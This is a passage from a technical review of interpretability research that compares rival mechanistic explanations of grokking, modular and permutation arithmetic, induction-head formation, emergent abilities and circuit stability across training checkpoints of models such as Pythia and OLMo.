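The measures also rely on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

A later theory, which Barez and colleagues also describe, treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, in which weight decay favours whichever performs well with smaller parameters. The theory predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize if training continued on too few examples, and that intermediate amounts of data could produce only partial generalization. Experiments confirmed both. Because the predictions came first, these results support the account of training more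 strongly than a curve interpreted afterwards would. But they too concern why training favours the generalizing circuit, not how that circuit combines $a$ and $b$.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some they replaced learned attention with a fixed pattern that weighted all positions equally. The networks with fixed attention also placed numbers on circles but appeared to combine them by a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza.

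A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of this midpoint from the centre gives half the angle of the sum, except that it may be off by half a turn. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, and MLP neurons can easily compute them. The Clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, but the Pizza doesn't. For one frequency, the two algorithms give answer $c$ these scores:

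$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. With $k = 1$, a Clock scores that answer 1 in both cases. A Pizza scores it 0.90 for 5 + 4, whose points are neighbours, but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, whose points are almost opposite.

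Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart in trained networks. They defined a measure called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on $a - b$ and near 1 if $a - b$ has no effect. It was 0.17 in their example network with equal attention and 0.85 in the one with learned attention. When they kept one circle at a time in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula still explained about 75%.

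Nanda and colleagues' progress measures would not easily distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Restricted loss keeps the waves in $a + b$ and discards the logits' variation with $a - b$. Averaged over all pairs with the same sum, the Pizza's extra factor is about 0.64, so restricting a Pizza network's logits leaves the Clock formula multiplied by 0.64, which still ranks the right answer first. Restricted loss would therefore also have fallen if their network had been learning the Pizza. Its fall is evidence for what the two algorithms share, a circular representation that produces waves in the sum.

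Distance irrelevance would be a more informative quantity to follow across checkpoints, because the two algorithms predict different values for it. Zhong and colleagues measured it on trained networks. The Pizza network also had three extra circles in its embedding, which gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the extra circles formed early to handle pairs at opposite points, where the main circles do badly, and that weight decay later left them with little influence. If so, ablating them should do more damage at an intermediate checkpoint than at the end of training.

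Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise from ordinary training. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. A true Clock should place every pair $(a, b)$ on the edge of a circle, at a position set by its sum. In both networks the pairs instead filled a disc, as expected if the network adds the points for $a$ and $b$ together. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in each case.

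Some of the same researchers had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) that all these networks share one strategy. In their account, neurons at each frequency respond when the answer is in a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. The output layer then selects the number that belongs to the active sets at every frequency. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a few are enough.

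Whether this is one algorithm depends partly on how much detail a description should include, and Zhong and colleagues' two example networks still differ in how their logits vary with $a - b$. Even so, the step in which the network multiplies sines and cosines is now the most doubtful part of the original explanation. It had survived ablations on the finished network and came with a clean training trajectory, but closer examination of finished networks produced evidence against it.

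### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over the task of multiplying permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and multiplying two of these permutations means carrying out one after the other. The result usually depends on the order. Like modular addition, this task is an example of group multiplication, in which a rule combines any two members of a set into a third.

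Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn an extension of the circular algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each permutation $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for their product $ab$. In the proposed algorithm, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

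$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. This score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the formula reduces to the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' third step.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on networks with a single hidden layer. In their main example, the formula explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits using only two representations (sets of matrices). They also used the formula to construct restricted and excluded loss, and found the same three phases of memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. They presented this as evidence that the method worked beyond modular addition.

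Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses cosets, which are equal-sized classes of permutations, such as all those that send the first object to the fifth place. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel when the product belongs to the neuron's coset. By combining such neurons, the network can compute where every object ends up without multiplying any matrices.

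Stander and colleagues found this pattern in the vast majority of neurons across 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case that records only whether each permutation is odd or even. They also replaced the hidden layer's usual function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that makes them positive. This should make it easier to detect whether the two numbers cancel, and the loss did fall, which the matrix account does not predict.

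Stander and colleagues could also explain much of their rivals' evidence. Counting the cosets that two permutations share gives scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so the good fit to the logits was compatible with either mechanism. Changes during training were also compatible with both. Stander and colleagues measured the ratio of a neuron's variation in activity within cosets to its overall variation. For one neuron, this ratio fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below 0.00001 at step 130,000. In a typical network, the median ratio fell sharply as the validation loss became small. Both teams thus had a measure, based on their own hypothesis, that changed in the expected direction as the network learned to generalize.

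Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. They noticed that the matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of vectors. The most common four-dimensional representation, for example, rearranges five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, and the network needs neurons for all 25 pairs. Weights have this structure exactly when they fit one representation and are also constant on cosets. The two earlier teams had therefore each described one aspect of the same neurons, which explains why progress measures based on either account would change as those neurons formed.

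Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation more strictly by turning it into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an explanation leaves out something important, the program has to allow for the worst case, so its guarantee is weak. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. Closer inspection found that many of the networks where it failed did not have the proposed structure.

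A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the program may have used a worse case than necessary. But when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism, they got results in the same direction as before, so those interventions are weaker evidence for cosets than they first appeared. The new explanation covers only about half of the networks.

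Progress measures did little to settle this dispute because they tracked structure that the rival accounts shared. Measures that assume no particular algorithm, such as the local learning coefficient, aren't biased toward one hypothesis, but they can't identify the algorithm by themselves.

Repeated training runs gave a more useful clue. Among 50 of Chughtai and colleagues' networks, one of two four-dimensional representations appeared much more often than the other. Their account could not explain this difference. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common one needs a set of five vectors and at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. More generally, networks most often learned the representations with the smallest sets. Wu and colleagues offered this explanation after the results were known, but it links a detail of their mechanism to the solutions that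 training tends to find.

### Where the waves come from

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain why training produces these mechanisms. In a two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start of training and how well its phases (the positions of its waves) line up. Weight decay later prunes the losing frequencies, which turns a noisy version of the mechanism into a clean one. Because this account ties the final frequencies to the initial parameters, it gives researchers something to check before training ends.

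*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theories of this kind assume waves are the relevant structure, because they analyse the parameters as a sum of waves from the beginning. The fact that waves can represent modular addition doesn't mean gradient descent has to find them. The paper instead tries to derive the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that a network that fails at a task can still contain parts of the mechanism for solving it. The networks were trained on data with so many wrong labels that they could not generalize, and they reached only 0.40% accuracy. But their weights contained waves whose phases had the relationship that addition requires. An idealized network with clean waves at the same phases reached 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an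 existing algorithm.

The idealized network got its phases from training, but the researchers supplied the clean waves and the rest of the design. The result therefore shows that the failed networks' weights contained information that someone could use to build a working adder, not that those networks were already adding. A progress measure that uses similar cleaning could detect a mechanism before the network can use it, so researchers also need to test the unmodified checkpoint.

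These mechanisms also appear in networks that don't receive numbers as tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image-generating model trained on pictures of modular sums. The model again combined periodic features through trigonometric identities, which makes it more plausible that networks commonly use waves to solve the task. But the study adapted Nanda and colleagues' method for reading waves from a network, so its results may not distinguish between different ways of combining them.

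### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts a network's behavior on inputs unlike its training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The networks saw no training strings that pass the first rule but fail the second, such as "())(".

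All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on unfamiliar strings some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group judged a string by its first bracket alone. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to identify attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, and this held separately for two-layer and three-layer networks.

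Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by making all the attention heads in a network attend equally to every earlier position. Networks with one type of nesting-related head, which consistently attended to the offending positions, became less likely to follow the rule. Networks with the other, much more common type, whose focus depended on how the string ended, became more likely to follow it. The more common type therefore worked against the nesting rule, even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it.

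Evidence from checkpoints has the same weakness, since a component that forms alongside a behaviour may not cause it and may even interfere with it. Li and colleagues found a milder case in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar sentences, but ablating them barely changed that behaviour.

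But the ablation results also depended on the inputs. In the bracket networks, making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings might therefore have dismissed heads that strongly influenced behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

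Checkpoints helped explain the networks that classified strings by their first bracket, all of which had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Other networks with this setup often applied the first-bracket rule to unfamiliar strings partway through training, before settling on counting. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The heads that work against the nesting rule probably have a different origin. They appeared more often in networks trained with weight decay, which should remove such leftovers, so Li and colleagues think they are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

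## Sudden changes in training and the induction head

Researchers could train hundreds of bracket classifiers and test each relevant head, but this is rarely possible with large language models. For these models, Olsson and colleagues studied training history, in which induction heads appear suddenly at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve. From this and other evidence, they proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size.

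### The bump in the loss curve

The study covered 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and a full-scale series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

They tracked the in-context learning score described earlier, $L_{500} - L_{50}$, and a prefix-matching score, which measures how closely a head's attention follows the induction pattern. The model reads a sequence of $n$ random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy, and the score is the average share of attention $A$ that the head puts there. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

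$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens and four copies, but the idea is the same. A head that always found its target would score 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads score 0.3 or higher and that the best reach 0.98.

Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). In models with more than one layer, the gap then grew to about 0.4 nats within a short window and stayed there. At that gap, the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability. The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, which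 was also the only time in training that the loss fell more steeply for a while before flattening again. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever came next last time should produce both the improvement and the new error. The researchers offered this single passage as an illustration, but the error is more informative than the timing of the change, because many mechanisms could improve predictions and few would make this mistake.

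### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated each one separately for small and large models. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Type | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
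| A change of architecture shifts both | Intervention in training | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Intervention on checkpoints | Strong | Medium | No data |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | None | None | Plausibility |
| The parameters show how the heads work | Analysis of parameters | Weak | None | None |
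| Large models resemble small ones on the other measures | Extrapolation | None | None | Analogy |

The intervention in training gave every head a simple way to see the preceding token. Normally, a head's key at position $j$ depends on the residual stream at that position. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could mix in the key from one position earlier:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

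where the head learns its own value of $s$ between 0 and 1. An induction head built this way doesn't need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Both results match what Olsson and colleagues expected if induction heads drive in-context learning. The change would also help any other mechanism that has to match on the preceding token, so it supports a family of mechanisms more than one particular head.

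Each ablation removed one head's output while holding every attention pattern at its previously recorded value, so the removal could not change where later heads attended. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition until the end of training. Ablating most other heads appeared to improve the in-context learning score. This happened because the damaged model was worse at predicting some tokens in its usual way, so copying could contribute more.

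In models with MLP blocks, removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend only on its average output, so the same result is harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models. They had examples instead, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that attended to the matching word when a text repeated a sentence in English, French and German. The same head also passed the test with repeated random tokens. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than copy literally, but it doesn't measure how much of a large model's in-context learning they supply. Olsson and colleagues rated their overall case for large models "medium, correlational".

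In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a different kind of check: replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized patterns. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, the textbook rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The rule is therefore a good but incomplete description of the head, which evidence about timing could not have shown.

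### What coincidence in time can show

Olsson and colleagues point out that two abrupt changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, so the changes are probably connected. However, one need not cause the other. The model may learn at this point to use the output of one layer in the next, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. In-context learning would then improve at the same time even if induction heads were responsible for only part of it.

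Repeating the observation in more models doesn't remove this problem. Models that shared a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order, and Aoyama and colleagues later found that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads form. Any two changes that depend on the data and the training schedule could therefore coincide at every model size, so a dozen models provide much less evidence than a dozen independent tests would.

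The learning rate schedule may have caused the transition. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window where the transition occurred. But the smeared-key models followed the same schedule as their controls and changed at a different time, which suggests that the schedule alone doesn't determine the timing.

Timing evidence is also only as precise as the checkpoints. In the full-scale models, each checkpoint came at twice the step number of the previous one. Two changes could therefore look simultaneous even if one happened just after a checkpoint and the other just before the next, when the model had read almost twice as much text.

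The coincidence is even weaker evidence about the finished model. The in-context learning score remained near 0.4 nats after the transition, but performance on the 50th token kept improving, so keeping the same gap probably became harder. Other mechanisms may have taken over some of the in-context learning while the score stayed flat. Olsson and colleagues accept that their argument is stronger for the transition than for the end of training.

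Interventions can narrow these possibilities. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that moving an induction circuit from a trained model into a random one recovered about 80% of the trained model's early advantage. But even a well-designed intervention depends on measuring the behaviour properly, and sudden changes are easy to mismeasure.

### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear abruptly as models get larger because of how they are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous ones show smooth improvement. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a correct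 answer goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument concerned models of different sizes, but it applies equally to checkpoints of one model. Several replies found jumps that a smoother metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds and found that their results clustered even under a continuous measure of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that still show jumps. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions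 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that some discontinuities might be real.

The induction transition holds up fairly well against this objection. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and the prefix-matching score is an average share of attention, so neither has a threshold that could make gradual progress look like a jump.

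The choice of metric can still distort the apparent order of events. Aoyama and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter model on repeated random sequences during training. The attention of its best head, the head's effect on the logits and the average rank of the right token all changed abruptly at about the same time, while accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it doesn't change if the right token climbs from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the heads formed before the behaviour improved, when in fact the model was already improving as they formed.

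### Gains that the average loss hides

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes. The loss averages over a huge variety of predictions, so many sharp drops at different times can add up to a smooth decline. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops by splitting the loss both by example and by direction of movement in parameter space.

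Splitting by example is enough if each one depends on a single skill. But an example that needs two skills may improve at two different times, and each improvement may be hard to see in its total loss. Their method, POLCA, therefore estimates how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement in a particular direction. For example $x$ and direction $b$, the main term between two checkpoints is

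$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \;\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the example's loss changes in that direction, and the second is how far training moved the parameters along it. A further term corrects for curvature. At successive checkpoints, Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply. They added up each example's loss changes along these directions over training, then grouped examples whose resulting curves had similar shapes.

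They tested this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds from tens, but didn't isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the digits in any of these groups involved a carry. The best POLCA group reached 97%. About 36% of the POLCA groups had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

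In a three-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with grammatical themes, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These groups are weaker evidence because the researchers refined the labels by hand and had no independent list of the skills the model should learn. They also tested only small models, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

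When POLCA showed a sharp change in one direction, the actual losses on the same examples often fell smoothly, because movement in other directions also affected them. A sharp change in one direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean a sharp change in behaviour. POLCA suggests where to look for a mechanism, but showing that a model suddenly acquired a skill would take a separate test of the skill.

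If hidden changes are common, two changes happening at the same time is weaker evidence that they are connected. A researcher who tracks enough heads and groups of examples will find some that change together by chance. It helps to predict in advance which examples a mechanism should improve and which it should make worse, as one can with the induction rule for "Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter".

### Deriving the transition in a minimal model

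Timing would be more useful if we knew why the parts of a circuit form when they do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives an explanation for a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. The model receives a list of $N$ items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label.

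They simplified the architecture so that each layer's output stays separate from its input, and assumed that all parameters start at zero and that each training step uses the whole data distribution. Under these assumptions, and with data that has no preferred direction, they proved that training can change the parameters in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of the 19 grew substantially:

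- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it, in the first layer.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it, in the second layer.
- $\gamma$ copies the label that the second layer found into the output.

Together these three form an induction head, and the loss dropped as they grew. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the three grew in almost the same way, but slightly faster. This shows that no other part of the model was needed to start the process, which Olsson and colleagues could not show for their larger models.

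Muşat and colleagues then proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that the three always emerge in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Before training, attention spreads evenly and returns an average of everything in the context. That average contains a little of the right label, so copying it to the output already helps, and $\gamma$ grows in time proportional to $N$. The untrained first layer also passes on a trace of each label's item, which gives $\beta$ something to match, but this signal is so weak that $\beta$ takes time proportional to $N^2$ to grow. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have grown, better attention in the first layer greatly improves the answer, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

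The part that acts first when the model runs is therefore the last to form. In the earlier Bayesian example, a researcher comparing two components in series with two in parallel assumed that the first in the series would probably form earlier. That assumption would be wrong for this model, and the observed order would count against the correct explanation. Language models may differ, since attending to the preceding token has other uses and could develop sooner.

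### Whether timing transfers between models

The minimal model predicts that longer contexts delay induction heads, but Aoyama and colleagues found that in models trained on ordinary text, longer contexts made them form after fewer training steps. Longer passages of real text make the right earlier token harder to find, but they also give the model more tokens to learn from at each step and more repeated pairs of words. In the minimal task, each sequence has only one question regardless of its length, so the extra difficulty outweighs any benefit of a longer context.

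From their experiments, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of tokens $N_{\text{form}}$ that a model has read when induction heads begin to form:

$$N_{\text{form}} \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and repeating six of the configurations with two more random seeds gave similar dates.

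Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that the transition begins after about 0.8 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192. For these models the formula predicts about 0.4 billion tokens, but the transition began at around 1 billion. Their slowly rising learning rate may explain the delay, since the formula has no term for it. The formula works well for models with similar training set-ups but may not work for others.

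It is less clear whether induction heads appear at the same point in models from different developers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a uniform baseline. By this measure, at least three induction heads had formed by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE.

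These dates may be closer together than they look. OLMoE already had the heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed earlier. For OLMo, requiring three heads to meet the threshold is a strict test, because only three do so even at the end of training. Other figures in the paper put OLMo's first head at 2 or about 10 billion tokens. In Pythia, the head that was strongest at the end of training had barely begun to form at 1.1 billion tokens, but a separate check found a head at 125 times the baseline by 2.1 billion, which is much earlier than 6 billion and closer to the formula's estimate. The three runs suggest that induction heads form within the first few per cent of training, but they are not evidence that one model's data or architecture delayed them.

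Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. It took 264 billion tokens of training in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE for half of all heads to become sinks, more than ten times as many as induction heads took to form. Because a mechanism can't rely on something that doesn't exist yet, induction heads don't depend on having many attention sinks. The timing is therefore more decisive here than it is for in-context learning.

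The share of heads that were sinks rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped from 7% to 70% between two OLMo checkpoints. Xu calls this jump a sharp phase transition and attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, treating their training data as the same. But the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training run. A head also counts as a sink only once it passes a fixed threshold, so many heads strengthening gradually together could produce the same jump. With only one run per model, chance differences between runs could also explain the contrast.

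Even when the date of the transition is clear, the heads that appear then may not be the ones that matter later. Xu compared the first induction heads to pass the threshold with the final ones and found that, in each model, only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. Three early heads in Pythia later became attention sinks. Ablating these three together when they first formed reduced accuracy on an induction task by 10 percentage points, but ablating them at the end of training did not reduce it.

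In OLMoE, one of the strongest early heads stopped attending to the token after the earlier occurrence and began attending to the earlier occurrence itself. It no longer qualified as an induction head, but ablating it still reduced accuracy by 3 points, from a baseline of only between 4% and 5%. A researcher tracking only heads that met the definition would have recorded this one as no longer part of the circuit, even though the model still depended on it.

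## Following circuits through the checkpoints of language models

When a head drops out of a circuit during training, another may take over its function, so the model keeps solving the task in the same way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that this usually happened in the Pythia models. Other studies found deeper changes. In one case, an internal state made a model's answers worse early in training and better by the end.

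### Stable algorithms in changing heads

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits for four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was IOI, and in the other three the models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, make a verb agree with its subject, or complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so the team used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each patch would change the output. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

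Familiar types of attention head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Individual heads sometimes changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed fairly level despite such changes.

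To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out how the finished model performs IOI. It uses much the same steps as GPT-2 Small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. They then used path patching to score each step at earlier checkpoints:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could contribute to the step}}$$

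Scores for the last step stayed above 70% and the others were generally above 50%, with no sharp change when heads swapped roles. This is good evidence that the finished model's algorithm also describes most of its training, though at a score of 50% other components could still contribute substantially. The evidence doesn't cover the start of training, because the team began measuring only once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. They regarded circuits from earlier checkpoints, where the models did badly on the task, as "generally not meaningful".

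Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that the model already predicts strongly, had the opposite effect in Pythia from the one they have in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small they act as negative name movers and push down the right answer. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when these heads act, and the heads push down the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong answer. The same behaviour in a head can therefore help or harm, depending on which words the rest of the model already favours.

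The lists of components in each circuit varied more than the steps did. They were generally steadier in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) casts doubt on how much such lists reveal about a task. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG to five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and a second method produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23. Ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. A list that stays the same across checkpoints may therefore consist largely of parts that every task needs, and the scores for individual steps are more informative.

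### Turnover in two OLMo models

Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, to test how well one circuit can represent all the examples of a task. For each example, they took the top 10% of components and measured what share also appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of the other examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for IOI the share then stayed between 19% and 26% until the end of the main training phase.

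A single circuit diagram therefore described the early model better than the later one. But the early model performed near chance on most of the tasks, so the components shared across its examples may not have been solving those tasks.

The last two checkpoints each followed a short extra phase of training on about 51 billion tokens of curated data. To measure how much a circuit mattered, Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating it with the damage from ablating random components of the same number and type:

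$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For IOI, a circuit containing the top 30% of components had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main phase. After the extra phase, which added only about 1% more data, it fell to between 9% and 13%. The model may have begun to use different components for different examples, since the share of components common to nearly all IOI examples also dropped, to 7%. But these figures alone don't show that the algorithm changed, because necessity also falls if random ablations start to do more damage, and this model has only 272 components.

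In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how a larger model, OLMo-7B, completes facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They used 160 facts and 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the finished model. They traced each prediction backwards through the network and kept the components whose contribution passed a threshold, rather than ablating components. They then sorted the attention heads by how widely each head contributed. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, while others contributed only to the subject and answer, to answers about one relation (such as capital cities), or to the answer for a single fact.

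The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. A general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 48% for a head that served single facts. Much of this turnover happened when the model could already answer well. It answered 80% of location questions correctly by 104 billion tokens, but took until 293 billion to do the same for questions about people.

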